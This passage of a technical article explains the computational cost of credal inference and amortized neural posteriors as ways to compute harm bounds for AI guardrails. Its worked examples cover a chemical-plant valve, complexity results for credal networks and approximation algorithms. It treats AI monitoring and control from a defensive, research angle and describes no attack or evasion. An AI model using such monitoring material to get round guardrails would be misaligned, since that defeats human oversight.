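# The computational cost of credal inference and of amortized neural posteriors

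## Sets of probabilities, learned posteriors and bounds on harm

Credal inference and amortized Bayesian inference are two ways of calculating with probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Credal inference works with a set of probability distributions and reports the smallest and largest probability that any of them gives to an event. Amortized Bayesian inference uses a trained neural network to quickly weigh competing theories by how well they fit the data. Some AI safety researchers are interested in these methods because either could supply a harm bound, a number meant to be at least as large as the true probability that an action causes harm. A guardrail, meaning a check on what an AI system does, could then reject any action whose bound exceeds a threshold. On most problems of realistic size, the exact calculation takes too much computation with either method, so in practice the bound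 is an approximation and can be lower than the true probability of harm.

### One action and two theories

Suppose a control system in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. The engineers have two theories, which are hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations and to harm, in this case a leak. One theory is that the valve is sound, and the other is that it is worn. Opening the valve has a 1% chance of causing a leak if it is sound and a 20% chance if it is worn. At the last inspection, a sensor alarm went off, which had a 10% chance of happening with a sound valve and a 60% chance with a worn one.

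In the credal approach, engineers keep both theories and every mixture of the two, without assigning probabilities to them. An equal mixture, for instance, gives a leak a probability of 10.5%. The result is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed (it contains its boundary, so some member reaches the largest value). The lower probability of a leak is 1% and the upper probability is 20%. If either theory is true, 20% is a valid harm bound.

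The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so the lower probability of no leak here is 80%. But a pair of bounds contains less information than the set it comes from. The entry gives the example of an urn of 90 marbles, 30 red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Blue and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3. Adding these gives 4/3, which is more than 1, while the probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3. Bounding the parts of a problem separately and then combining the bounds can therefore give a much looser answer than the set supports.

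The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, the probability of each theory before the data are observed. For example, if 90% of valves of this type are sound, the theory that a particular valve is sound has a prior of 90%. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior probabilities.

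| Theory | Prior | Chance of alarm | Prior × chance | Posterior | Chance of leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve is sound | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Valve is worn | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The posterior predictive is the probability of an event averaged over all theories, with each theory weighted by its posterior probability. For the leak, it is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 8.6%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the action if it used this figure, but would block it if it used the upper probability of 20%.

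If the valve is sound, blocking the action wastes an opportunity, but if it is worn, the average of 8.6% is less than half of the true risk and fails as a bound, even though the arithmetic is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with another committee, in which one unknown member holds the correct theory. Averaging the members' predictions goes wrong when the correct member is in a minority. Taking the most pessimistic prediction avoids this problem but gives a far-fetched theory as much power as a well-supported one. As a compromise, the paper proposes searching for a theory that is pessimistic about harm and still plausible given the data. The theorems behind this proposal require the true theory to have had some prior weight.

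Credal sets can also be updated on data. The standard rule updates every member separately and drops any that gave the evidence probability zero. If the engineers will commit only to a prior between 5% and 30% for a worn valve, the alarm raises that range to between 24% and 72%, and the probability of a leak then lies between about 5.6% and 14.7%. If they allow every prior from 0 to 100%, their set is beyond dispute but too wide to use, because the range after the alarm is still 0 to 100%.

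Total variation distance measures how far an approximate posterior is from the correct one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give the same event. Suppose a faulty program reports a posterior of 90% sound and 10% worn when the correct answer is 60% and 40%. The distance is 0.30, and the program's posterior predictive probability of a leak is 2.9% instead of 8.6%. In general, two posteriors at distance *d* give predictive probabilities of harm that differ by at most *d*. This bound is often loose, as in this example, where the gap is 0.057, but it holds whatever the theories imply about harm.

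### Why the exact answer is expensive

With two theories, the whole calculation fits in a table. But real theories have many variables, and the number of combinations multiplies with each one, so thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint settings. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use wet grass as an example. The chance that grass is wet when it rains is easy to state, but calculating the chance that it rained, given wet grass, requires a sum over every combination of other explanations, including snow, sleet and sprinklers. Even when the rules are known, the calculation can be infeasible. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but computing optimal play is still out of reach.

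In credal inference, the largest probability over a credal set with finitely many corners always occurs at a corner, so the valve example has only two candidates to check. In a credal network, each variable has a credal set for each setting of the variables it depends on. Each candidate combines one corner from every local set, so there can be billions of candidates, just as there can be billions of joint settings.

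Computer scientists classify problems like these by how the running time grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. For example, the question of whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true or false to its variables is in NP, because one assignment that works proves it. PP is the class of majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments make the formula true, which no single assignment can settle. PP contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. Bayesian inference resembles the majority question because it adds up weights over all the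 possibilities, while finding the worst member of a credal set resembles searching for one assignment that works.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If this belief is right, no algorithm is fast on every input, but a particular input may have a structure that makes it easy, and an NP-hard problem can be quite manageable at the sizes that matter.

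### Sampling, fitting and the direction of the fit

Monte Carlo methods replace a sum over all possibilities with an average over random draws. To estimate the chance of a leak, a program draws a theory from the posterior, simulates opening the valve, records whether it leaked, and repeats. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 8.6% has a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many draws. When a program can't draw from the posterior directly, it can use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk among theories that visits each one, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only ratios such as 0.06 to 0.09, so the program never has to compute the total over all theories, which would take much longer. Pakman and Paninski (2018) note in *Amortized Bayesian inference for clustering models* that MCMC is accurate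 in the limit but slow, and that it is hard to tell when the walk has gone on long enough. The walk can also stay for a long time around one group of good theories and never reach another.

Missing a theory matters much more for some harm bounds than for others. If the valve example had a third theory, with a posterior probability of one in a thousand, under which a leak is certain, 1,000 independent draws would miss that theory about 37% of the time. The posterior predictive would then be too low by about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters, but a bound that takes the maximum over the sampled theories would be 20% when it should be 100%.

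In variational inference, the user picks a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters until the member *q* is as close as possible to the posterior *p*. This is typically much faster than MCMC, but as Pakman and Paninski note, it doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the posterior has two separate peaks and the family has only single-peaked members, even the closest fit will have the wrong shape.

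The choice of how to measure the closeness of an approximation *q* to the true posterior *p* bears directly on harm. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric. The forward divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), averages log(*p*/*q*) over draws from the true posterior, while the reverse divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), averages log(*q*/*p*) over draws from the approximation. Suppose the true posterior is 60% sound and 40% worn, and the approximation puts everything on the sound valve. The forward divergence is infinite, because *q* gives no weight to a theory that has weight under *p*. The reverse divergence is only about 0.51, because draws from *q* never include the missing theory. A method that minimizes the reverse divergence can therefore fit one peak of the posterior and drop the rest, a failure known as mode dropping, and in this example it would report a 1% chance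 of a leak. Minimizing the forward divergence pushes *q* to cover everything that *p* covers, but also spreads weight over regions where *p* has little. The reverse divergence remains popular because it needs draws only from *q*, which take little compute, while the forward divergence needs draws from *p*, which the user doesn't have.

### Paying for inference in advance

Simulation can avoid that obstacle. A program draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and stores the pair. After many repetitions, an optimizer trains a neural network to take the data as input and assign high probability to the theory that produced them, which amounts to minimizing the forward divergence averaged over simulated datasets. In the valve example, a well-trained network would output 60% and 40% when the alarm sounds, and about 95% and 5% when it stays silent. In this method, called amortized inference,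 nearly all the computation happens once, in training, and each later query takes a single run of the input through the network (a forward pass).

*Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews networks that estimate a model's parameters. Training took from a few minutes to a few hours, after which the networks were typically at least a hundred times faster than classical estimators. One example is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian calculation. Training a network for a single dataset makes little sense. If a conventional sampler needs half an hour per dataset and the network needs ten hours of training, the network starts to save time after about twenty datasets. A guardrail that has to check every action of a busy AI system would reach that point quickly.

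Amortized posteriors can also be accurate, at least where someone can check them. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure*, Habermann, Radev and colleagues (2026) compared their networks with Stan, a standard MCMC program, on three statistical models. The largest, a model of the UK's Breeding Bird Survey, has more than 6,500 parameters. The networks' posteriors closely matched Stan's on all three.

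The answer is still approximate, and the errors have several sources. One network has to serve all inputs, so it usually fits each a little worse than a separate optimization would; *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) calls this loss the amortization gap. The family of output distributions may be too simple, as with the two peaks. The network has also learned only from its simulator's output. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), whose network reads a pair of datasets and returns a bell curve, states that the approximation is valid only over the range of data the training simulator covers. Training also minimizes average error, so a network with an excellent average may be badly wrong on a rare query. This matters for harm bounds because that query could be the one about a dangerous action.

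### Two research agendas

Two proposals for safe AI use these calculations. Guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a policy or an action against that specification. The guarantee is meant to be quantitative, though it may be probabilistic. In the version that Bengio and colleagues studied in 2024, the world model is a posterior over theories, the specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm, and the verifier compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with an acceptable level. A credal set could replace the posterior, with the upper probability as the bound. Nobody yet knows whether such a system can be built for an AI that acts in the open world.

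Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues in 2025, is designed to be a non-agentic system that explains observations and answers questions without goals of its own. Its world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, under a prior that favors theories with short descriptions. Its inference machine is a neural network that approximates the posterior predictive to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system could serve as a guardrail that would block another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts harm, ordinary training may leave a network relying only on the theory that doesn't. Averaging over the posterior includes both theories in the estimate of harm.

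For training, the proposal looks to amortized methods such as GFlowNets, neural samplers that build an object step by step and produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. Perfect training would yield exactly the right probabilities, so more computation should bring the network closer to them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that perfect training is far off. Researchers had tried these methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. With finite computation, the sampler may miss a whole region of good theories, and only trying every theory would guarantee finding them all. For smaller errors, where the network has found the right region but assigned the wrong probabilities within it, the paper suggests putting confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and making the guardrail's threshold stricter to match.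 Those intervals would have to come from an estimate of the network's error.

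## Exact bounds in credal networks: which cases are hard and which are easy

For problems with dozens of variables, researchers describe a credal set with a graph. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) takes its opening example from a US intelligence estimate, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was "a serious possibility". When asked for a number, the people who wrote it gave odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. Mauá and Cozman draw the reasoning as a graph of eight yes-or-no variables. Arrows lead from an assassination and from a coup to a regime change, and from the regime change to a decision to invade. That decision has arrows to an attack, a military build-up and a wave of propaganda. The attack and the build-up each have an arrow to the eighth variable, an invasion.

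A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table with one row for each combination of its parents' values, and each row contains one probability distribution. Regime change has two yes-or-no parents, so its table has four rows. The probability of a complete scenario is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. A credal network has the same kind of graph, but each row contains a credal set. For a yes-or-no variable, this is an interval of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%. A Bayesian network is a credal network in which every credal set has a single member.

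### Two meanings of a missing arrow

Missing arrows in a Bayesian network stand for independence. Given its parents, each variable is independent of all the others except those it influences, directly or through a chain of arrows. Independence has more than one definition for sets of distributions, and the choice of definition affects both the bound and how hard it is to compute.

Two variables are strongly independent if they are independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme point, or corner, of their joint credal set. The strong extension of a credal network is the joint credal set based on this kind of independence. To build it, one picks a distribution from every row, multiplies them as in a Bayesian network, repeats this for every possible selection, and adds all mixtures of the results. The strong extension is suitable when some Bayesian network with this graph is correct and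 the engineers are unsure only of its numbers.

Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition than strong independence. A variable X is epistemically irrelevant to Y if learning the value of X leaves the credal set for Y unchanged. The epistemic extension is the largest joint credal set that satisfies this condition throughout the graph. A variable's distribution can shift when variables elsewhere in the graph change, as long as it stays inside the credal set given by its parents' values.

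Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, illustrate the difference with three variables that take the values 0 and 1. Two parents, with no arrow between them, are each 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Their child is 0 when the parents agree and 1 when they differ. If the parents are 0 with probabilities *a* and *b*, then under strong independence the child is 0 with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The lowest value is 1/2, which occurs when either probability is 0.5. The highest is 0.52, when both are 0.4. Under epistemic irrelevance the lower probability drops to 5/11, and the upper probability, which Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, add in a longer treatment, rises to 5/9. These joint distributions attain the four bounds:

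| Bound | Both parents 0 | Both parents 1 | First 0, second 1 | First 1, second 0 | Child is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, lower | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strong, upper | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Epistemic, lower | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 ≈ 0.455 |
| Epistemic, upper | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |

In the last row, the first parent is 0 with probability 1/2 when the second parent is 0, and with probability 2/5 when the second parent is 1. Both probabilities lie in the permitted range, so the distribution belongs to the epistemic extension. But the parents are correlated, and they take the same value more often than independent variables with those ranges could.

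Suppose that agreement between the parents causes harm. A guardrail with a 54% threshold would allow the action under strong independence, where the upper bound on the probability of harm is 52%, and block it under epistemic irrelevance, where the bound is 5/9 (55.6%). The epistemic extension always contains the strong extension, so its upper probability is at least as high. If the engineers omitted a common cause of the two parents from the graph, the true probability of harm could be 5/9, and the strong bound would be too low even if it were computed exactly.

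### Why the maximum lies at a corner

The upper probability of 0.52 occurred with *a* and *b* each at an end of its interval. With *b* fixed, the formula for agreement is a straight line in *a*, and a straight line over an interval is always highest at one end. The same argument works for any credal network under strong independence. If every row but one is fixed, the probability of an event is linear in the remaining row, so some corner of that row's credal set maximizes it. Moving the rows to corners one at a time therefore gives a combination of corners that attains the overall maximum. When there is evidence, the target is a ratio of two linear functions, which also reaches its maximum at a corner. Mauá and Cozman prove this for networks whose rows have separate credal sets with finitely many corners. They also prove that every combination of local corners is an extreme point of the strong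 extension, so no combination is redundant and a program cannot delete any in advance.

The Yugoslavia graph has 18 table rows. If each contained an interval, there would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations to check, which is easy for a computer. Each further row doubles the count. Twenty yes-or-no variables with two yes-or-no parents each have 80 rows in total, and so 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, combinations. Checking a billion combinations per second would take about 38 million years.

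Variables with more values can produce many more combinations of corners. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) gives the example of a three-valued variable with three three-valued parents. This network has 30 rows, and if each row's credal set has three corners, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion. A single row can also have a huge number of corners if its credal set is described by inequalities. For example, if a variable has 21 values and each of the first 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, those 20 inequalities produce a credal set with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million.

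Evidence sometimes removes many of the candidates. Da Rocha and Cozman show that when an observed variable has no children, only the largest and smallest probabilities of its observed value matter in each row. For example, if the observed variable has two parents, all three variables have three values, and every credal set has five corners, this reduces the number of combinations from 48,828,125 to 12,800. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of rows.

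### A search on top of a count

Complexity results concern the yes-or-no question of whether the upper probability of an event, given the evidence, is greater than some stated number. An algorithm that answers this question can also find the upper probability to within about one in a million, by answering it for twenty well-chosen numbers.

For a Bayesian network, the same question about its single probability is PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PP, the class of majority questions. For a credal network, an algorithm has to find the right combination of corners, and testing each combination means answering a PP question. The matching class is NP^PP, which is defined like NP except that checking a proof may require answers to PP questions. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (Cozman,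 de Campos and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2004) states that inference with the strong extension is NP^PP-complete and sketches a proof. Mauá and colleagues (2013) gave the full hardness proof.

The proof starts from E-MAJSAT, a problem known to be as hard as anything in NP^PP. Its input is a logical formula whose variables are divided into choice variables and chance variables. The question is whether some setting of the choice variables makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the chance variables. The proof then converts the formula into a credal network. Each choice variable becomes a parentless variable whose probability of being true can be anything from 0 to 1, and each chance variable becomes a parentless variable that is true with probability 1/2. Each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula becomes a further variable, with its inputs as parents and its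 truth table as its probability table. The last of these variables is true exactly when the whole formula is true.

At a corner of this network, every choice variable is either certainly true or certainly false, so the probability that the formula is true equals the fraction of settings of the chance variables that satisfy it. Take the formula "at least two of *A*, *B* and *C* are true", with *A* as the choice variable. If *A* is true, three of the four settings of *B* and *C* satisfy the formula, and if *A* is false, only one does. The upper probability is therefore 3/4, and since this exceeds 1/2, the answer to the E-MAJSAT question is yes. A fast algorithm for upper probabilities would answer every such question quickly. The proof also covers epistemic irrelevance, because the two extensions give the same bounds when there is no evidence, the parentless variables are completely unconstrained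 and all other rows are precise.

Exact bounds can be easier to compute on simpler graphs. A polytree has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and a tree is a polytree in which no variable has more than one parent. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and a tree has treewidth 1. The table combines the results that Mauá and colleagues collected in 2014 with those in Mauá and Cozman's survey. In the table, P means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

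| Graph and query | Values per variable | Bayesian network | Credal network, strong independence | Credal network, epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any graph | Two or more | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |
| Bounded treewidth | No limit | P | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Polytree | Three or more | P | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Polytree | Two | P | P | Open in 2014 |
| Tree, with evidence | Three or more | P | NP-hard | P |
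| Tree, no evidence | Any number | P | P | P |
| Naive Bayes (one parent, all other variables its children) | Any number | P | P | P |
| Hidden Markov model, last hidden state | Any number | P | P | P |

The hardness result for trees is surprising because trees are the easiest graphs for Bayesian networks. It requires only one three-valued variable, which can have a precise distribution. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number corresponds to one branch of the tree, which ends in an observed variable with interval-valued rows. Choosing a corner for those rows assigns the number to one of the two groups. The upper probability of the root's third value is highest when the groups balance, so computing it exactly would be enough to determine whether an equal split exists.

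### What the credal set adds

Inference in Bayesian networks is also hard in general. Every known exact algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth in the worst case, and Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed in 2010 that this is essentially unavoidable if deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable takes exponential time. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. On a large, densely connected graph, both the posterior and the credal bound are therefore infeasible to compute in the worst case. Credal inference adds a search to the counting that Bayesian inference already requires. Its complexity class, NP^PP, contains the Bayesian class, PP, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

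Credal sets make a bigger difference on sparse graphs. If the treewidth stays small, exact inference in a Bayesian network with hundreds of variables takes polynomial time. Replacing the precise rows of the probability tables with credal sets makes the same problem NP-complete under strong independence. Simplifying a model until ordinary inference is fast may therefore still leave the credal version intractable.

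Bayesian and credal networks also differ when there is no evidence. In a Bayesian network, 10,000 Monte Carlo draws then estimate the probability of harm with a typical error of at most half a percentage point, however large the network. No similar shortcut exists for upper probabilities in credal networks unless P equals NP. When all of the formula's variables in the network from the E-MAJSAT proof are choice variables, the upper probability that the formula is true is 1 if some setting satisfies it and 0 if none does. Any algorithm with a guaranteed error below 1/2 could tell these cases apart and would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2005) showed that approximation with a guaranteed error remains hard even on polytrees if the variables can have any number of values.

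The hardness of trees matters less for a guardrail. In the partition proof, a list that can be split almost evenly gives nearly the same upper probability as one that can be split exactly evenly. With twenty ten-digit numbers, the two probabilities can differ only beyond the twentieth decimal place. A harm bound doesn't have to be that precise, and a polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for networks with bounded treewidth and a bounded number of values per variable.

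### Interval messages on binary polytrees

*2U* (Zaffalon and Fagiuoli, 1999) presents an exact algorithm for polytrees in which every variable has two values. The algorithm runs in polynomial time under strong independence and builds on belief propagation, Judea Pearl's method for Bayesian networks. Cutting any arrow of a polytree splits the graph into two parts, so computations in one part require only a short summary of the other, called a message.

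A message down an arrow, from parent to child, is the probability that the parent is 1 given the evidence on the parent's side of the arrow. A message up an arrow is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on the child's side if the parent is 1, divided by its probability if the parent is 0. After one message has gone each way along every arrow, Bayes' rule gives each variable's posterior. If *m* is the probability that a variable is 1 given the evidence above it, and *r* is the combined likelihood ratio from below, the posterior probability that the variable is 1 is *mr*/(*mr* + 1 − *m*).

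In 2U, each message is an interval. The algorithm finds its endpoints by trying the endpoints of the incoming intervals and of those in the variable's own table. The posterior rises with both *m* and *r*, and the two depend on different rows, so their lowest values together give the exact lower probability, and their highest values give the exact upper probability.

The lecture slides *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) give a small example. A variable *Y* is 1 with probability 0.8. Its child *Z* is 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 if *Y* is 0, and between 0.7 and 0.9 if *Y* is 1. When the observed value of *Z* is 1, the likelihood ratio ranges from 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, to 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The algorithm combines only these two ends of the message with the prior of 0.8. This gives the exact range for the posterior probability that *Y* is 1, which is about 82.4% to 90%.

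The restriction to two values is essential because an interval describes the whole credal set of a two-valued variable, so the messages lose no information. For a three-valued variable, the credal set is a region in a triangle and can have many corners. If the messages include only the lower and upper probability of each value, they lose information, as with the urn of colored marbles, and the final bounds can be too wide. If the messages include every corner, their size can grow exponentially as they move through the graph.

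Cozman and colleagues point out that a network of two-valued variables can contain pieces denser than a polytree, as long as every row in those pieces is precise and the pieces connect to one another like a polytree. Inference then takes essentially the same amount of computation as in a Bayesian network with the same graph. This gives someone designing a model for a guardrail a reason to put the intervals in the tree-like parts, if the evidence allows it.

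### Trees and hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a system whose state changes over time and is visible only through noisy readings. In the chemical plant, the hidden state could be the valve's wear each week, and the readings could come from a sensor. Each state depends on the one before, and each reading depends on the current state. In the imprecise version, the table rows contain credal sets. A guardrail could use the probability that the valve is badly worn now, given all the readings so far. Mauá and colleagues proved that exact bounds on this probability, which concerns the last hidden state, can be computed in polynomial time for any number of states and under either concept of independence.

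The algorithm picks a candidate number *μ* and tests whether the upper probability of bad wear is greater than *μ*. This is true if some distribution in the set makes the joint probability of bad wear and the readings greater than *μ* times the probability of the readings. To check this, the algorithm works backwards from the last week. It gives the last state a score of 1 − *μ* if it is bad wear and −*μ* otherwise. For each possible state in the week before, it chooses the distribution over next states with the highest expected score. It then multiplies this score by the probability of that week's reading, using the upper end of the interval if the score is positive and the lower end if it is negative. The result is the score for the earlier state, and the process repeats back to the first week. If the final score is positive, the upper probability is greater than *μ*, and the algorithm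 tries a higher *μ*. Otherwise, it tries a lower one. With fifty weeks and ten states, each *μ* requires only about 500 small optimizations. Interval Markov decision processes, which add actions to this kind of model, rely on a similar backward calculation.

The two concepts of independence agree here because the best choice at each step depends only on the current state. Epistemic irrelevance also allows the choice to depend on earlier states and readings, but this doesn't improve the score here, though it can for other queries. Mauá and colleagues give an example with two hidden states and two readings, in which the query is about the first reading and the evidence is the second. Under strong independence, the probability of the queried value lies between 4/7 (about 57%) and 5/8 (62.5%). Under epistemic irrelevance, it lies between 13/28 (about 46%) and 23/32 (about 72%). The second range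 is wider because epistemic irrelevance lets the probability of the second reading vary, within its interval, with the value of the first, even though no arrow connects them.

For trees in general, de Cooman and colleagues developed a polynomial-time algorithm for epistemic irrelevance in 2010, while the strong version is NP-hard even though its set is smaller. The strong version is harder because it requires the same choice for a row wherever that row enters the calculation, which links distant parts of the problem. The epistemic version allows a separate choice each time. An engineer who believes in strong independence can still use the epistemic bound on a tree, because it is never below the strong one, but it is looser, by more than nine percentage points in the example above.

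### Exact search on hard networks

An exact answer may still be possible for a particular network despite a worst-case result. In 2004, Cozman and colleagues reported that exact methods had handled polytrees of about 15 variables and denser networks of about eight three-valued variables. Later algorithms improved on this by sharing work between combinations of corners. Mauá and Cozman describe one that eliminates the variables one at a time and keeps a list of partial results. Each partial result has one part for the probability of the evidence with harm and another for the probability of the evidence without harm. The algorithm can discard a partial result without affecting the upper bound if another has at least as much probability on harm and no more on the absence of harm.

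In the worst case the list still grows exponentially, but on a large collection of synthetic networks it usually stayed short enough for an ordinary computer. The algorithm was also faster there than an earlier method based on integer programming. When it finishes, the upper probability is exact. A guardrail with a fixed time limit cannot rely on the algorithm finishing in time, because the length of the list depends on the numbers in the tables as well as on the graph.

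## Approximate credal bounds and the direction of their error

When an exact search takes too long, a guardrail has to use an approximate upper probability, and the consequences depend on whether the approximation is too high or too low. Suppose the chemical plant's valve can be sound, worn or cracked, with a 1%, 20% or 60% chance of a leak, respectively. The engineers put the probability of a sound valve between 50% and 80%, a worn one between 10% and 40%, and a cracked one between 5% and 20%. The worst distribution in this credal set is 50% sound, 30% worn and 20% cracked, which gives an 18.5% probability of a leak.

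An inner approximation searches only part of the credal set. A program that tried just two corners, 80/10/10 and 50/40/10, would report an upper probability of 14.5%. An outer approximation searches a larger set that contains the credal set. A program could drop the requirement that the three probabilities add up to one and set each to its maximum. It would report 0.8 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20.8%.

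A guardrail with a 16% threshold would allow the action if it used the inner figure, although the exact bound is above 16%. With a 20% threshold, a guardrail using the outer figure would block an action that the exact bound permits. Only the outer approximation is safe as an upper bound on harm, but its errors can block useful actions.

### Merging nearly equal partial results

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks*, turned the exact elimination algorithm described above into an approximation with a guaranteed error. It assumes strong independence and a finite list of candidate probability tables for each variable. The exact version works as follows:

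1. For each candidate table, the program makes a pair of identical copies. One will track the evidence without harm and the other the evidence with harm. Extra tables of zeros and ones remove the harmful outcomes from one side, the harmless outcomes from the other, and everything that contradicts the evidence from both.
2. The program picks a variable and gathers every list whose tables mention it. It multiplies the pairs in every combination, one from each list, and sums over the variable's values. This leaves one new list of pairs that no longer mention the variable.
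3. It compares the pairs entry by entry under the pruning rule described above, and deletes any pair that another one dominates.
4. After the last variable, each pair is just two numbers, *l* without harm and *r* with harm. The posterior probability of harm is *r*/(*l* + *r*), and the largest value on the list is the upper probability.

For example, suppose the final pairs before pruning are (0.30, 0.02), (0.25, 0.03) and (0.40, 0.05). The program deletes (0.30, 0.02) because (0.25, 0.03) dominates it. The remaining pairs give 10.7% and 11.1%, so the upper probability is 11.1%.

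Pruning doesn't always keep the lists short, so the approximate version also drops pairs that are similar to others. It divides the positive numbers into bands, where the top of each band is *α* times the bottom. If every entry of one pair falls in the same band as the matching entry of another, the program keeps only one of the two pairs. The number of bands therefore limits how long a list can grow.

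Each merge can change an entry by at most a factor of *α*. In a network with *n* variables, the errors multiply to at most *α*ⁿ in each of *l* and *r*, and so to at most *α*²ⁿ in the posterior. Mauá and colleagues set *α* to 1 + *ε*/(4*n*), which keeps the total factor below 1 + *ε*. They prove that if the exact upper probability is *x*, the algorithm returns a number between *x*/(1 + *ε*) and *x*. When the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, the running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in 1/*ε*. The journal version, *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012), reports that no such scheme was previously known for credal networks.

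The error is relative, which suits rare harms. With *ε* = 0.1, an exact upper probability of 22% gives a result between 20% and 22%, and an exact value of one in a million gives at least 0.9 in a million. A guarantee of accuracy to within one percentage point would be useless in the second case. The result never exceeds the exact value, because every pair on the list comes from an actual combination of candidate tables. It is therefore an inner approximation, and becomes a valid upper bound only after multiplication by 1 + *ε*.

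The polynomial bound can also have a very large exponent. The proof limits the length of a list to roughly (4*n*²*b*/*ε*) raised to the power 2*ω*, where *b* is the number of bits in the input and *ω* is larger than the number of entries in any intermediate table. A table over four two-valued variables has 16 entries, so the exponent is above 32. With four-valued variables, the table has 256 entries and the exponent is above 512.

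Mauá and colleagues tested both versions on randomly generated networks with 10 to 30 variables and treewidth of at most four. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 2 GB of memory. They compared the results with those of an earlier method based on integer programming. The table gives the share of networks solved and the median time for some of the groups.

| Networks | Exact | Approximate (*ε* = 0.1) | Integer programming |
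|---|---|---|---|
| General graph, 10 variables, 2 values, 4 tables each | 100%, 4 s | 100%, 3 s | 73%, 11,445 s |
| General graph, 10 variables, 4 values, 4 tables each | 100%, 248 s | 100%, 238 s | 3%, 8,459 s |
| General graph, 20 variables, 2 values, 2 tables each | 95%, 113 s | 96%, 95 s | 46%, 8,039 s |
| General graph, 30 variables, 2 values, 2 tables each | 26%, 8,560 s | 30%, 4,032 s | 3%, 9,484 s |
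| Polytree, 20 variables, 4 values, 4 tables each | 6%, 20,669 s | 6%, 13,484 s | 36%, 5,393 s |
| Tree, 20 variables, 4 values, 2 tables each | 96%, 89 s | 96%, 73 s | 13%, 29,022 s |

Pruning shortened the lists far more than merging did. The networks in the second row have about a million combinations of tables, but pruning kept the longest list in the exact algorithm to an average of 46,147 pairs. Merging reduced this only slightly, to 42,664, because the bands are so narrow. With 20 variables and *ε* = 0.1, *α* is 1.00125, so two entries can merge only if they agree to within about an eighth of a percent. Searching for pairs to merge also takes time. On networks of this size, the guarantee of polynomial time made little practical difference.

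### Searches inside the set

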